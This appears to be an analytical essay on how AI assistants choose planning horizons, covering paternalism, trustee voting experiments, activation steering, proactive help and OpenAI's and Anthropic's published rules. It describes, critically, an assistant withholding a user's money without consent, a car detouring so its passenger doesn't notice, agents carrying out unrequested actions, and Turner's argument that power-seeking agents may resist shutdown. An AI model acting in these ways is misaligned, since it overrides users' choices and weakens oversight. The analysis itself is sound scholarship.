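The models' default choices were less stable than their choices under a clear deadline. When the prompt gave no horizon and listed the early payment first, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later payment 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 94% of the time. When the prompt listed the later payment first, the figures fell to 23% and 17%. Both models mostly picked the second option, so the advice a user gets could depend on the order in which she mentions her choices.

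Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were much less sensitive to order, but the size of the later payment mattered. Both always waited for $300,000 or $500,000, but for $100,000, Claude Opus 4.7 waited 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 waited 63%. The overall figures of 94% and 88% therefore overstate how firmly these models would advise the user in the running example to wait.

### Changing the horizon by prompt or by steering

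A user might try to correct a model's default by telling it to think long-term. Mazyaki and colleagues tested this by instructing models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". They estimated a discount factor under each instruction and took the difference, which could be at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented.

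The two responsive models also waited more readily in the role of a finance minister and less readily when the prompt described a national disaster. They favoured the future when told to answer as an AI. None of the 12 models changed its choices consistently when told that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. These models are now old, and the frontier models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested later responded strongly to a stated number of years. A user who wants a ten-year plan is probably safer asking for "ten years" than for "the long term", though neither experiment compared the two wordings in the same model.

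Developers can also intervene in the model's internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 whether the model was processing a short-term or a long-term option. This gave them a direction in the activity that corresponds to thinking about the longer term. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting this direction while it ran.

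At the best setting, steering towards the long term multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Steering also changed open-ended advice. Asked what a team facing a major organisational challenge should focus on, the model stressed resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and deadlines and urgent communication when steered towards the short term. Another language model scored the answers to 13 such questions from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term. The average score shifted by as much as 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 points towards the short term. Even stronger steering made the text incoherent.

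Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. They did not check the scores against human judgments, and the scoring model partly looked for words associated with the short or long term. An answer can talk about resilience without correctly accounting for consequences in year ten. If steering comes to affect plans as well as vocabulary, a developer could use it to match the horizon each user states. The developer could also apply a horizon of its own, and users would see no instruction in the conversation that revealed the change.

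### An experiment with delegates and trustees

An assistant that plans over its own horizon is acting as what political theorists call a trustee, a representative who acts on an independent judgment of people's interests. Theorists have long argued over whether representatives should be trustees or delegates, who act as the people they represent would choose. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

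Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles in simulated votes. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. The votes covered ten contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. They phrased each topic in two opposite ways, so a vote for one was a vote against the other.

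The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Each first gave a default vote on whether the policy would benefit society as a whole, without seeing a biography. These default votes leaned liberal on contested topics. As a delegate, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

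Fulay and colleagues used two formulas. The first divides the next 30 years into six periods of five years, with u₀ as the score for the first period and u₅ as the score for the last:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here α is a discount factor for each five-year period. At α = 1, all six periods count equally. At α = 0.5, the first five years carry about half of the total weight. The second formula uses only two scores, one for the short term and one for the long term:

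U = α × u(short) + (1 − α) × u(long)

Under both formulas, the trustee votes yes if U is higher when the policy passes. But an α near 1 gives the distant future nearly full weight in the first formula and gives the long term almost no weight in the second, so anyone combining results from the two has to reverse one of the scales.

On contested topics, trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed with the model's default far more often than delegates did.

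| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On topics with an expert consensus, the defaults nearly always matched the experts' position, and most trustees also moved towards it. Agreement with the experts rose by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and by 4 for Claude Haiku. Averaged over the four models, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose trustee votes matched the experts' position slightly less often than its delegate votes did.

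The shift was concentrated among Republican and lower-income profiles. On contested topics, agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62% for Republicans and from 78% to 81% for independents, and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% for those earning under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. If real assistants behaved this way, the people whose views differed most from the model's would lose the most influence over their own plans.

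Some of the trustee scores look unreliable. GPT-4o mini scored at least 97% of the profiles as better off if tariffs rose, and also if tariffs stayed low. Claude Haiku's scores favored both allowing and banning genetically modified food for most profiles. These models seem to have given higher scores to whichever policy was proposed. Using opposite phrasings limits the effect of this bias on the averages, but the bias can still exaggerate individual results. For example, support for increasing immigration rose from 59% among delegates to 92% among trustees, while opposition to reducing it rose only from about 70% to 88%.

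All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current assistants would vote. The two larger models showed a wider gap between the roles than the smaller ones, so there is no obvious reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. GPT-4o invented the voter profiles, so the experiment can't show whether the delegates predicted real people's votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests.

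### Why a long view leaves more room for the model's opinions

One explanation for the drift towards the default is that a user reveals less about her distant future than about next year. The model has to fill that gap, and it will use its general beliefs about what is good for people.

A standard formula for combining two uncertain sources shows how this could work. Suppose the retraining user says that managing other people would make her miserable. Her words suggest that a management job would score 30 out of 100 for her, while the model believes that such jobs score 80 for people in general. The best estimate is then

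estimate = w × 30 + (1 − w) × 80, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much people differ, and s is the likely error in judging her from what she says today. If s grows as the assistant looks further ahead, w shrinks. In the table, τ is 20 and the values of s are invented.

| How far ahead | s | Weight on her words (w) | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 10 years | 20 | 0.5 | 55 |
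| 30 years | 40 | 0.2 | 70 |

If her alternative is a job that scores 50 throughout, the assistant would advise against management when looking one year ahead and in favor of it when looking ten or thirty years ahead, even though she has told it nothing new. The change in advice is good forecasting if the figure of 80 rests on evidence, for example that most people who dread managing come to enjoy it, but it is a problem if the figure reflects an opinion about which careers are worth having. She can't tell from the recommendation which of these the figure is based on.

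The voting experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Moving from a delegate to a long-term trustee changed the horizon, but it also changed the task from predicting a vote to scoring a benefit, and either change could have affected the result. Two of the profiles show the difference.

Maria is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored the outcome for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term if the policy passed, and at 75 and 50 if it failed. Under the second formula, the totals are equal at α = 0.5, so the vote changes to yes once the long term gets more than half the weight.

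Margaret is a Republican in poor health who helps to support her family. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored passing the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and not passing it at 50 and 40. Passing scored higher over both terms, so no choice of α could produce a no vote. Her vote changed because the model was no longer predicting what she would choose. Its reasons for the scores included her health and money but not her belief in self-reliance.

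The results by party are ambiguous too. The gap between Democratic and Republican profiles in agreement with the default was 73 percentage points among delegates and 24 among long-term trustees. The smaller gap among trustees could reflect the biographies having less influence on long-range estimates, or party affiliation being a better predictor of how someone votes than of whether a pension would help them.

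Comparing the scores for the six periods could test this explanation more directly. If it is right, the scores for years 25 to 30 should vary less between profiles than those for the first five years, and should be closer to the model's general view. The task would be the same in every period, so only the distance into the future would change. Until someone reports that comparison, the claim that a longer horizon itself gives the model's opinions more influence remains a plausible inference.

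### What the assistant may know better

The best argument for letting an assistant use its own horizon is that it may know much more than the user about distant consequences. It has learned from records of what happened to people who retired early, skipped vaccinations or borrowed against their homes, while most users make such decisions only a few times. On topics with an expert consensus, the long-term trustees raised Republican profiles' agreement with the experts from 68% to 87%. A delegate that faithfully copied a user's mistaken belief about vaccine safety could harm her.

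Anderson and colleagues add that people value advisers who take a longer view than they do. A good mentor doesn't praise every idea, and a therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells, even though people might be more pleased if they did. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or challenge them as a coach would. The assistant would give its reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues accept that this doesn't fully remove paternalism, since defaults and labels can steer the choice of mode.

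A plan's total value depends on how good each year would be and on how much each year counts. An assistant that knows more than the user may be better at estimating the first, but the second depends on her priorities, which data about other people's lives cannot settle. The assistant can therefore tell the retraining user how nurses' pay and health tend to change over twenty years, and then plan over the two years she cares about.

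There is also little evidence that models' existing knowledge makes their advice better for people. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. The models whose default changed with the order of two options were not applying superior knowledge of year ten in both orders.

An assistant needs a default horizon because it can't ask the user for one before every small request. Fulay and colleagues argue that an assistant that acts as a trustee should tell the user so explicitly. It could state its horizon in a single sentence, such as "I've planned for the next three years and assumed you want some savings left at the end." If the user disagrees, she can change the horizon before acting on the plan.

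## Preparing further ahead than the user wants

An assistant that looks past a user's horizon may find something worth preparing for and must then decide what to do. Suppose a user with $2,000 a month to spend asks for a one-year budget. The assistant expects her second year to be harder, so it withholds 10% each month. After a year it is holding $2,400 that she never asked it to save. She may be grateful, or she may feel that it had no right to withhold the money.

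### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for one person to act paternalistically towards another. The act, or failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy. The other person has not consented to it. The person acting does so only because they believe it will do the other person good.

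The reserve meets the first condition because it leaves the user with less to spend. Dworkin finds this condition the hardest to define. It clearly covers lying, imposing conditions, and withholding information that someone has a right to. A harder case is a father who distrusts one child with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the first child's behalf. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what the father interfered with. The user's case is easier because the $2,000 was hers.

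The second condition is met if she doesn't know about the reserve, because she has then neither agreed to it nor refused it. This holds even if she would have said yes had the assistant asked.

The third condition concerns the reason for the act, so the reserve can be paternalistic and still leave her worse off. Suppose, as with the retraining user, that the good she gets from a month's spending is the logarithm of the amount she spends. Cutting her spending from $2,000 to $1,800 reduces that good by ln(2,000/1,800), or about 0.105, each month. If she also has $2,000 a month in the second year, the reserve lets her spend $2,200, which adds only about 0.095 a month. The reserve helps her only if her second-year money falls below $1,800 a month, or below about $1,550 if she discounts the second year by a factor of 0.87.

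If the developer earned a commission on her savings account, the reserve might fail the third condition, because her good would not be the only reason for it. In that case it would not be paternalism in Dworkin's sense, but she would have more reason to object.

*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition of paternalism. Interfering with someone's decision-making meets the first condition, and indifference to their values can take the place of acting without their consent. On this definition, an assistant with general permission to manage a user's money could still be paternalistic if it saved 10% for every user without considering what this one cares about.

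### From thinking ahead to taking control

An assistant can prepare for the user's second year in ways that range from harmless to controlling. The table assumes she has asked for a one-year budget and agreed to nothing else.

| Step | Example | Interferes with her choices | Without her consent | For her own good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking ahead privately | It estimates her rent in year two | No | Yes | Yes |
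| Telling her | It mentions that her lease ends in month 14 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preparing reversibly at no cost | It drafts a second-year budget that she can delete | No | Yes | Yes |
| Committing her money, time or data | It moves $200 a month into savings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering or restricting her choices | It presents $1,800 as her whole budget | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With every step, the assistant plans beyond the user's time horizon for her benefit, without being asked. Only committing her resources and steering or restricting her choices also interfere with what she can do, so only these steps meet all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism.

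The boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. Private thinking stops being harmless if the assistant opens her medical records to improve its forecast, because she may not have meant to share them for that purpose. Telling her about the lease once informs her, but telling her every week may wear her down until she gives in. Drafting a budget does her no harm, but opening an empty savings account in her name could mean sending a bank her identity documents, which she can't take back.

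The same $200 can also fall at different steps, depending on how the assistant handles it. If the assistant suggests saving it and waits for her answer, it has only informed her. If it moves the money and lists the transfer in her budget, it has committed her money. If it hides the transfer and tells her she has $1,800 a month to spend, it has also steered her, because she can't object to a reserve she doesn't know about. If she finds the money in month 8 and the assistant refuses to release it, it is restricting her outright.

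In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) count an AI system as assistive only if it helps people advance the plans and projects that matter to them. A reserve for a degree she hopes to start in year two could meet that standard if she agreed to it, but one based only on a general belief in saving would have a weaker claim. London and Heidari also object to putting every part of a life on a single scale of value, as the logarithm above does. For example, the missing $200 might be what she spends each month on visiting her mother.

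### When interference might be justified

Philosophers who accept some paternalism disagree about how much. John Stuart Mill gave the example of someone about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him go if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. In the version of soft paternalism that Dworkin attributes to Joel Feinberg, others may step in when a person is not acting fully voluntarily, to inform him or point out a flaw in his reasoning, but must respect any voluntary choice he then makes.

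A soft paternalist could therefore accept an assistant that pauses a user's large purchase to mention that her lease ends in month 14. If she still wants to buy after hearing this, the assistant has to let the payment through. Only a hard paternalist could defend withholding the reserve all year after she had asked for it back.

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines soft paternalism as the view that interference is justifiable only when the person did not choose in a "substantially voluntary way". If present bias were enough to make a choice involuntary, an assistant could call itself a soft paternalist while overruling almost any short horizon a user chose. That seems too permissive, because someone who sits down to plan a year's budget is acting less on impulse than someone who smells donuts through a shop door.

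Dworkin also separates weak paternalism, which corrects only the means people choose to reach their own ends, from strong paternalism, which corrects the ends too. A user's horizon can be a means or an end. If she chose one year because she mistakenly thought her lease ran for three, a weak paternalist could correct her. If she knows about the lease and cares more about this year, her horizon reflects what she values, and only a strong paternalist could set it aside. The assistant usually can't tell which is true without asking her.

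Another defence of paternalism is that restricting someone's autonomy now can protect more of it later. Mill used this kind of argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. The argument might justify slowing down a user who is about to sign away her house, but it gives little support to the reserve, since being short of money in month 13 would rarely rule out most of her later choices.

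### A game in which the user can overrule the assistant

An assistant can change what a user does without preventing her from doing anything. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models a machine that can choose what to propose but can never forbid anything. The paper adapts the grid of restaurants and donut stores that Evans and colleagues used. A person who wants to eat healthily asks a self-driving car to take her to the nearest vegan restaurant, and the direct route passes a donut store.

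At each step the car proposes a move. The person sees that move, but not the rest of the route, and either allows it or pays a cost to replace it with her own. The cost stands for her reluctance to take over a task she has delegated. She overrides the car when

V − Q(a) > c

Here V is the value she expects from doing what she thinks best, Q(a) is the value she expects if she allows the proposed move a, and c is the cost of overriding. To calculate Q(a), she assumes the car will do exactly what she would do from the next step on.

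The person discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), while the car discounts exponentially, by a factor of 0.95 per step. When k is 7.5, one of the values in the experiment, a reward one step away keeps about 12% of its value for her and 95% for the car. When k is 0.5 or less, she is happy with the direct route. When k is 2 or more, she plans to drive past the donut store but stops when she gets there, and the result depends on the penalty for overriding.

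| Cost of overriding | Outcome when k is 2 or more |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | She takes over and stops for a donut |
| Between about 0.21 and 0.4 | She would overrule the direct route, but allows a detour that avoids the store |
| 0.4 or more | She lets the car take the direct route to the vegan restaurant |

Even small penalties like these can decide whether she intervenes, because with k at 7.5, the vegan meal as a whole is worth less than 0.2 points to her from five steps away. The meal takes away 10 points on arrival and gives 20 a step later.

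The car doesn't know k or c at the start. In the middle range, it first tries the direct route, but she overrules it near the donut store, so on later trips it turns off early and takes a detour that adds two steps. At the turning she is still far enough from the store to intend to drive past it, so she sees the detour as a small waste of time that isn't worth correcting. The detour works partly because she misunderstands what the car is doing.

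Whether the detour is help or manipulation depends on what she has agreed to. She asked for help with eating healthily, so the car is serving her goal, and she remains free to turn back. A person who knew her own weakness might have chosen the detour herself. But asking for help with the goal does not mean she agreed to the detour, and the car keeps her from noticing a decision she might have wanted to make.

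Under Dworkin's test, an influence limits someone's autonomy if she would reject it on learning of it, and it would then stop working. Suppose the car said, "I'm going the long way to avoid the donut store." If she would be furious, the silent detour was manipulation, but if she would agree, it did her little wrong, though telling her would still have been better. If she had asked only for a ride to lunch, the car would have had no such goal to appeal to. The user with the one-year budget is closer to this last case, since she never asked for help with saving. Çelikok and colleagues suggest that future versions could let the machine explain its reasoning.

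The game also shows how a developer could get the outcome it wants without removing any option. Raising the penalty for an override from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the outcome from a stop for donuts to a vegan lunch. An app could do this by asking for a password and a reason before it releases the $200. These extra steps would also make the app worse at learning from her. In a second simulation, where the person understood the environment correctly and the machine did not, the machine learned from overrides to do almost as well as the person.

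All the people in these experiments were simulated. Like Evans and colleagues, Çelikok and colleagues ignored delay when they judged success, so the detour counts as an improvement no matter what she wanted when she was outside the donut store.

### Keeping options open for a user whose goals are unclear

The car knew where its passenger had asked to go, but an assistant looking past the end of a one-year budget may not know what the user will want by then. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an assistant in this position. It has a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and must act before the human tells it which is the true one. The paper calls this a delayed-specification assistance game.

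They prove that the value of what the assistant does in the meantime has two parts:

value = (1 − γ) × E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)]

E is the expected value, γ is the discount factor, s₀ to sₜ are the situations the assistant passes through, and t is the step at which it learns the goal. R̄ is the reward averaged over the possible goals, so the first part measures how well the assistant serves her on average before it learns her goal. POWER measures how well it could pursue each possible goal from step t, averaged over all of them. The best policy balances serving the average goal now against staying able to serve whichever goal turns out to be hers.

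Suppose that in a year the user might want to retrain, move abroad or stay where she is, and the assistant considers these equally likely. Putting $2,400 towards a non-refundable course deposit would be worth 10 to her if she retrains and nothing otherwise. Keeping the money as cash would be worth 7 in every case. The deposit is worth 3.3 on average, so the assistant should keep the cash. It should pay the deposit only if it thinks she is more than 70% likely to retrain.

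Keeping options open matters more when the assistant will learn the user's goal soon. If it never expects to learn the goal, the second part of the formula disappears, and the best it can do is serve the average of the possible goals. A reserve for unknown purposes therefore makes the most sense if the assistant is going to ask the user what the reserve is for.

The proof generously assumes that the assistant can see everything relevant about the situation and is given probabilities for the user's possible goals. It also assumes that the user eventually reveals the whole goal truthfully, at a time the assistant can't affect. Real users reveal their goals in pieces, change them, and may never reveal them fully. An assistant can also influence when they speak up, for instance by asking or by never bringing up the subject.

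The last assumption matters because POWER belongs to the assistant. If the assistant holds the $2,400 in an account that only it can manage, it gains options and she loses some, whereas she keeps those options if the money sits in her own account, where she can see and spend it. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that, in a range of situations, keeping options open is the best way to serve most goals, and this includes avoiding being switched off. An assistant that prepares for anything she might want could therefore ask for more money, data and permissions, whoever she is and whatever she has said.

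One remedy is to penalise the assistant for gaining or losing the ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. Turner and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds, one with a crate that the agent could push irreversibly into a corner and one with a person it could bump into. They told the agent its true goal halfway through a 20-step run. Across 1,000 randomly drawn goals, the penalised agent did better than an ordinary one 78% of the time in the first world, but only 49% of the time in the second. Caution seems to help most when the alternative is an irreversible mistake. Under the same penalty, an assistant should hesitate to sign the user up for a three-year contract or to build up a fund under its own control.

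### When people welcome unrequested help

Help can be unwelcome even if it takes nothing from the user. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 571 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation with an AI tool. In one version, the workers asked the tool for help. In another, the tool offered help and waited for an answer, and in a third, it delivered a finished draft without being asked. Participants rated how much the help made them doubt their competence and how willing they were to accept it.

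| | Help on request | Unrequested offer | Unrequested draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to self-image | 2.47 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
| Willingness to accept help | 5.38 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Both kinds of unrequested help felt more threatening than requested help, and the offer was no less threatening than the draft. An earlier experiment with 761 people also found unrequested AI help more threatening than requested help (2.70 against 2.37). These effects are small. In the second experiment, the type of help explained about 2% of the variation in how threatened people felt. Participants were also imagining a task in which colleagues would judge their work, and someone alone with her household budget may be less sensitive. Still, asking her "Would you like help saving for next year?" can annoy her even though it leaves the decision to her.

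The timing of a suggestion matters a good deal. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed professional programmers during five days of normal work with an assistant that suggested improvements to their code. When a suggestion came just after a programmer had saved a finished piece of work to the project, they opened it 52% of the time. When it came just after they had rejected one of the AI's edits, they opened it 31% of the time and dismissed it 62% of the time. One programmer said that these follow-ups felt like advertising. The study recorded only 229 suggestions, and active use fell from 18 machines to 8. Still, the results give some reason to mention month 13 once the budget is finished, and not right after she has turned down a savings goal.

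People also seem to prefer a useful fact to a general offer. In a study of 20 people, *ProAgent* (2025) found that participants liked concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, but often saw questions about whether they needed help as interruptions. Since 90% of them had never used a proactive assistant, some of these reactions may fade with experience. However, *Pro²Assist* (2026), which gives step-by-step help through smart glasses, raises the concern that experienced users may find this help intrusive. "Your insurance bill is due in month 13" is therefore probably a better opening than "Do you want to plan further ahead?", at least for someone who has not budgeted for that bill before.

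*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports from a review of earlier research that people differ in how much initiative they welcome, and that an assistant better preserves their control when it asks or explains before acting. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Participants were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health. In their written answers, they often wanted the AI to do much of a task while a person kept oversight or the final say.

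People who have the final say may not use it well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent then carried out 148, or about 60%, of its unrequested actions in this group, and people had approved 133 of those when prompted.

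The group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that approved every action separately. This complicates the view that a tap on "approve" is consent. If the $200 transfer appears among ten other requests that day, the user may approve it without forming any view about her second year. To get real consent to a longer horizon, an assistant should ask about the horizon once, separately from routine approvals.

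None of these studies tested preparing for a period beyond the one the user asked about, so they are better evidence about how to raise the subject than about whether people would be glad a year later that the assistant raised it.

### The case for light intervention

Some economists defend interventions that do a lot for people who make mistakes and cost others almost nothing. Colin Camerer and colleagues named this "asymmetric paternalism" in 2003. Leaving aside administrative costs, an intervention passes their test if

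p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of people who would otherwise make the mistake, B is what each of them gains, and C is what each of the others loses.

Whether a reserve in a budget does more good than harm can depend on how easily people can refuse it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of people who ask for a one-year budget have overlooked a large bill, and a reserve would save each of them $300 in interest and late fees. If the other 70% can switch the reserve off using $5 worth of their time, the average gain across everyone is $90 and the average cost is $3.50. But if the reserve locks the money away until month 12, and each of the others gives up $150 worth of things they would rather have had, the average cost rises to $105, which is more than the gain.

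The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a similar idea, which they call libertarian paternalism. They favor "nudges", which change how people see their options without forbidding any of them or significantly changing the incentives. Making it slow and tiresome to refuse would not count as a nudge. Dworkin points out that many nudges, such as warning labels, are not paternalistic by his definition because they don't interfere with anyone's liberty.

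Thaler and Sunstein also argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it might as well be the healthy food. An assistant presenting a budget likewise has to show some figure first. The argument works best when the user has given no horizon. This user asked for a one-year plan, which gives the assistant a starting figure of $2,000. Showing her $1,800 instead would replace her choice with the assistant's.

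Critics object that nudges often work without people noticing. In one experiment, a picture of eyes above an office coffee machine led workers to pay for more of their coffee, though most either hadn't noticed it or hadn't connected it with paying. An assistant can avoid this by telling the user that it has set $200 aside, why, and that people tend to leave such settings alone. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which telling people about a default did not weaken its effect, so the assistant may lose little by being open.

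Being open about a default doesn't answer the complaint that defaults exploit poor reasoning. An automatic reserve works because people rarely change settings, and each year that it works gives the user another reason to leave her planning to the assistant. Surveys of whether users mind may not settle the matter, because users who approve of a savings default may just approve of saving. In experiments that Dworkin describes, people on the political left and right mostly supported nudges illustrated with their own side's aims and opposed the others.

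The case for asymmetric paternalism is also weaker for a personal assistant than for a government. A pension regulator has to choose one default for millions of people without knowing which of them are making a mistake. An assistant serves one person, so it can ask her whether she wants $2,400 set aside, and it should leave the money alone if she says no.

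## What developers' published rules tell assistants to do

In their published rules, Anthropic and OpenAI both ask assistants to point out later consequences and leave the decision to the user. The rules mostly cover how much an assistant should infer from a request, so they affect the planning horizon indirectly and leave much to the model's judgment.

Anthropic released its rules, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. As of late November, it had announced no later version on its *Claude's Constitution* web page. OpenAI published a new edition of its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026.

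### Five considerations for Claude

Suppose the retraining user asks Claude to budget her $12,000 over twelve months. She withdrew $5,000 of it from a retirement account, so she will owe $1,500 in tax and penalties in month 14. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things Claude should pay attention to when someone gives it a task. Most of the examples are about computer code, but they apply fairly easily to a budget.

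| Consideration | Example in the constitution | What it suggests for her budget |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want radical changes to it | She wants a one-year budget, not a career plan |
| Final goals | Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them | It should mention the tax bill, but not necessarily budget for it |
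| Background desiderata (unstated standards) | A programmer probably wants to keep using the same coding language | She probably expects to be able to pay her rent in month 13 |
| Autonomy | Claude can object to the way a user wants to fix a bug, but should respect her wishes | She decides how much to keep for later |
| Wellbeing | Claude might notice that a user is afraid of losing her job | It should consider how this year's spending will affect her afterward |

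Her final goals and unstated standards give Claude a reason to consider terminal value, even though she mentioned only twelve months. Only the wellbeing consideration refers directly to the long term. Claude should give "appropriate weight" to the user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, but Askell and colleagues don't define how much weight is appropriate. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and accept that this makes Claude's behavior less predictable. One reply might therefore suggest spending $1,000 a month, and another $875 to leave enough for the tax bill. Both could be consistent with the constitution.

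Askell and colleagues also say that, in promoting a user's long-term flourishing, Claude should not be paternalistic or dishonest, or assume too much about what the user "really" wants. To serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them, Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. That wisdom is more helpful for deciding how to treat a user than how far ahead to plan, because most people agree that flattery is harmful and moralising is disrespectful, but disagree about how much comfort to give up this year for the sake of the next decade.

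The constitution also contains a test based on reflection: relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. The test is narrower than the theory of reflective endorsement because it covers only reliance. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the answer changes if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. If the retraining user asks for an essay for her course, Claude should therefore consider the skills she is paying to learn as well as tonight's deadline. The test does not permit Claude to set her money aside because she would probably approve later.

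### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The new Spec is built on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both values favor telling the user about month 14, and human agency also favors letting her decide what to do about it.

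The passage closest to the idea of a reflective horizon is an OpenAI instruction quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Under this instruction, GPT should consider how a user might react to relevant facts, "overlooked consequences" or a chance to think more slowly. GPT can raise these points and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. In effect, the user's reflective horizon can influence what GPT tells her, but it gives GPT no authority to act. If she tells GPT to stop managing her calendar, it should stop, even if it predicts that she will regret this.

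*Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, gives a reason for this kind of restraint. The company wrote that it values human autonomy and doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. The same reasoning applies to time horizons. If OpenAI trained its models to overrule users' short-term plans, one company's opinion about saving would affect the finances of a very large number of people.

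The Spec's new section on context and memory limits what a model can infer about someone's horizon from earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the section, a model should not store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. So the retraining user's "twelve months" should not carry over to a later question about her pension. This rule fits the surveys in which people gave different horizons for different financial decisions.

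GPT must distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority. If a user asks for a ten-year plan, GPT can't shorten it just because her past spending looks impulsive. If she asks how it used what it knows about her, it should answer fully and accurately, so she could learn, for example, that it assumed a three-year horizon because of something she said last spring.

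### A one-year span and silence about later years

Under both sets of rules, an assistant that knows about the tax bill should not give the retraining user an $875 budget and let her think it is all she can spend. It also should not give her a $1,000 budget without mentioning the bill. This follows from the constitution's example about pointing out bugs and from the Spec's guidance on overlooked consequences.

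The rules differ slightly on how to handle an ambiguous request. Claude should ask for clarification if the request is genuinely ambiguous. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Spec, GPT should cover the possible meanings if it can, so it might show her both budgets. Seeing both is probably more useful to her than another question, since there are only two simple versions to compare.

An assistant that can move her money needs to be more careful. KIberblick reports that before a costly action, or when something is unclear or sensitive, a model should state its assumption or ask. OpenAI's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details change. Moving $125 a month into a tax reserve she never mentioned seems to call for a similar check.

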